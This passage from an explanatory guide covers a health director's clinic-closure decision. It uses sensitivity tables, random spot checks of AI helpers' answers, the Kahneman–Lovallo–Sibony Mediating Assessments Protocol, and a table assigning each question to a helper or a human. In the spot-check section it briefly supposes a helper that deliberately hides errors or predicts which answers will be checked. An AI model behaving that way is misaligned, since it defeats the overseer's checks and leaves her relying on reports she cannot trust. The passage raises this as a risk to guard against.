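| What changes | In the plan | Verdict flips at | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of an added hour compared with a saved one | 1 | 1.35 | Value |
| Added time per visit for those who lose | 40 minutes | 54 minutes | Fact |
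| Time saved per visit by those who gain | 6 minutes | 4.4 minutes | Fact |
| Patients who lose, out of 20,000 | 2,000 | about 2,610 | Fact |

The first row makes the value judgement easier because the director only has to decide whether an added hour of travel matters more than 1.35 times as much as a saved one. If she thinks it clearly matters twice as much, the plan fails on travel time, and she doesn't need a more exact figure.

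She can use the other rows to decide what to check. The added journey could well take 54 minutes if the estimate of 40 comes from summer roads, so somebody should drive the routes in January. The saving of 6 minutes may need checking even more, because an error of just over a minute and a half would reverse the result.

Changing one figure at a time can miss smaller errors that together change the verdict. If the added journey is 45 minutes rather than 40, and an added hour counts 1.2 times as much as a saved one, neither change is enough alone. Together they multiply the loss by 1.125 × 1.2 = 1.35, which eliminates the gain.

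The results also depend on which verdict she is testing. Once she includes the 4 million and values every hour at 100, the plan is ahead by 4.28 million, and an added hour would have to be worth 635 before the plan failed. None of the factual errors in the table would then change the verdict. But if she concludes that the changes in travel time exactly cancel the saving, an error of 200,000 in the staff costs would determine the verdict. She should therefore form a rough view of the values before she chooses which facts to check.

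### Spot checks

When a helper has answered hundreds of similar questions, the director can check a random sample. If 5% of the answers are wrong, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error by checking 60 of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). She needs about the same number of checks whether the helper has estimated 2,000 journeys or 200,000.

Rarer errors take far more checks to find. If 1% of answers are wrong, she needs about 300 checks to have the same chance of finding an error. If there is a single disastrous mistake among 1,000 answers, 60 checks will find it only 6% of the time.

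The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding at least one error in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%. A helper that deliberately hides errors, or one whose training has removed the errors people notice, could make that chance much lower. It would be lower still if the helper could predict which answers she will check.

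The method can fail completely when the check shares the helper's errors. If she checks the helper's journey times against the same summer map it used, all 60 will agree even if they are wrong for winter, so she needs independent evidence such as a bus company's winter records.

When she finds an error, it is usually better to ask what caused it and whether the same cause affects other answers than to reject the whole batch. If she rejected every batch in which she found a mistake, she would reject 45% of the batches from a helper that is right 99% of the time. Random checks are as likely to pick a trivial answer as a crucial one, so she should separately check every answer that could change the verdict.

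### Judging the parts before the whole

Even if the answers are reliable, the director may form an impression on the first day and interpret everything else based on it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) sets out the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which is meant to prevent this.

Their main example is a board that has to decide whether to buy another company:

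1. Before the evaluation starts, the decision maker chooses a handful of important topics, such as the quality of the other company's managers.
2. A team investigates each topic separately and rates how strongly the evidence on that topic supports the purchase, ignoring how important the topic is.
3. The board members review each rating, first individually and then together. They make no general comments about the purchase at this stage.
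4. When the board has settled every rating, it looks at them side by side, discusses the purchase as a whole and votes.

The board considers make-or-break topics first and can stop early if it finds something like accounting fraud. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman told an interviewer that one of the protocol's essential purposes is "basically to delay intuition".

Most of the evidence comes from job interviews, where dozens of studies have found that structured ones lead to more accurate decisions. In 1956 Kahneman replaced the Israeli Army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted a recruit's later performance better than an intuitive judgement from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best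 predictions.

There is much less evidence for strategic decisions. One venture capital firm adopted the main features of the protocol, and its members reported that it saved time and led to some distinctly better investments. But Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony add that "quantitative effects will take years to assess." Strategic decisions are also harder to check than predictions about recruits, whose later performance can be compared with the prediction, because nobody will see how the director's patients would have fared under the plan she rejected.

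The protocol does not give the topics explicit weights, because executives dislike formulas that leave no room for intuition and because the topics may interact. Leaving out weights suits a plan whose parts can replace one another. The army's results support it less well, since a simple average did better than unaided intuition. The director could calculate a weighted score and then ask why her overall judgement differs from it.

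Helpers could read the whole plan and investigate the topics, but they should not see one another's ratings. The ratings are harder to delegate. A helper that rates the chapter on travel as "moderately favourable" has weighed 18,000 small gains in journey time against 2,000 large losses. For that chapter, the helper should report the journey times and the director should give the rating.

### An allocation for the clinic plan

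The table applies the seven tests to the director's original questions and splits one of them in two. "Helper" means the director accepts the answer, subject to random spot checks. "Helper with checks" means she, or someone with independent evidence, checks that particular answer before relying on it. "Human" means helpers may supply facts and arguments, but she or the board answers.

Some of these entries would change with the plan. For example, if the authority could run the mobile unit for six months while keeping both clinics ready to reopen, the forecast of lost patients would need less checking, because the trial would provide better evidence and a mistake would be easier to undo.

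| Question | Who answers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the saving of 4 million include the unit's costs? | Helper with checks | Easy to check against the budget, and an error could flip a close verdict |
| Where do the travel times come from? | Helper | The source is easy to look up |
| Do they hold in winter or for people without a car? | Helper with checks | An added journey of 54 minutes would flip the verdict on travel time |
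| Is a saving of 6 minutes worth anything? | Human | A value judgement, which patients' own views should inform |
| Who are the 2,000 patients? | Helper | Records give the answer, and random checks work well on many similar entries |
| How many of them would stop coming? | Helper with checks | Nobody can verify the forecast in advance, and it depends on how the helper counts doubtful cases |
| Can many small gains make up for a few large losses? | Human | Informed people disagree, and the verdict may depend on it |
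| What would the authority do with the money? | Human | The board has the right to choose |
| Which treatments can the unit provide, and what happens when it breaks down? | Helper with checks | A missing treatment or backup could rule out the plan |
| Does the authority owe more to people who already live far from care? | Human | A value judgement for which the authority must answer to patients |
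| Could it close one clinic and keep the other? | Helper | One helper can cost both options together, using figures checked for other questions |
| How hard would it be to reopen the clinics? | Helper with checks | The answer determines how costly every other mistake would be |
| How sure should the director be before she signs? | Human | It depends on how bad she thinks each kind of mistake would be |
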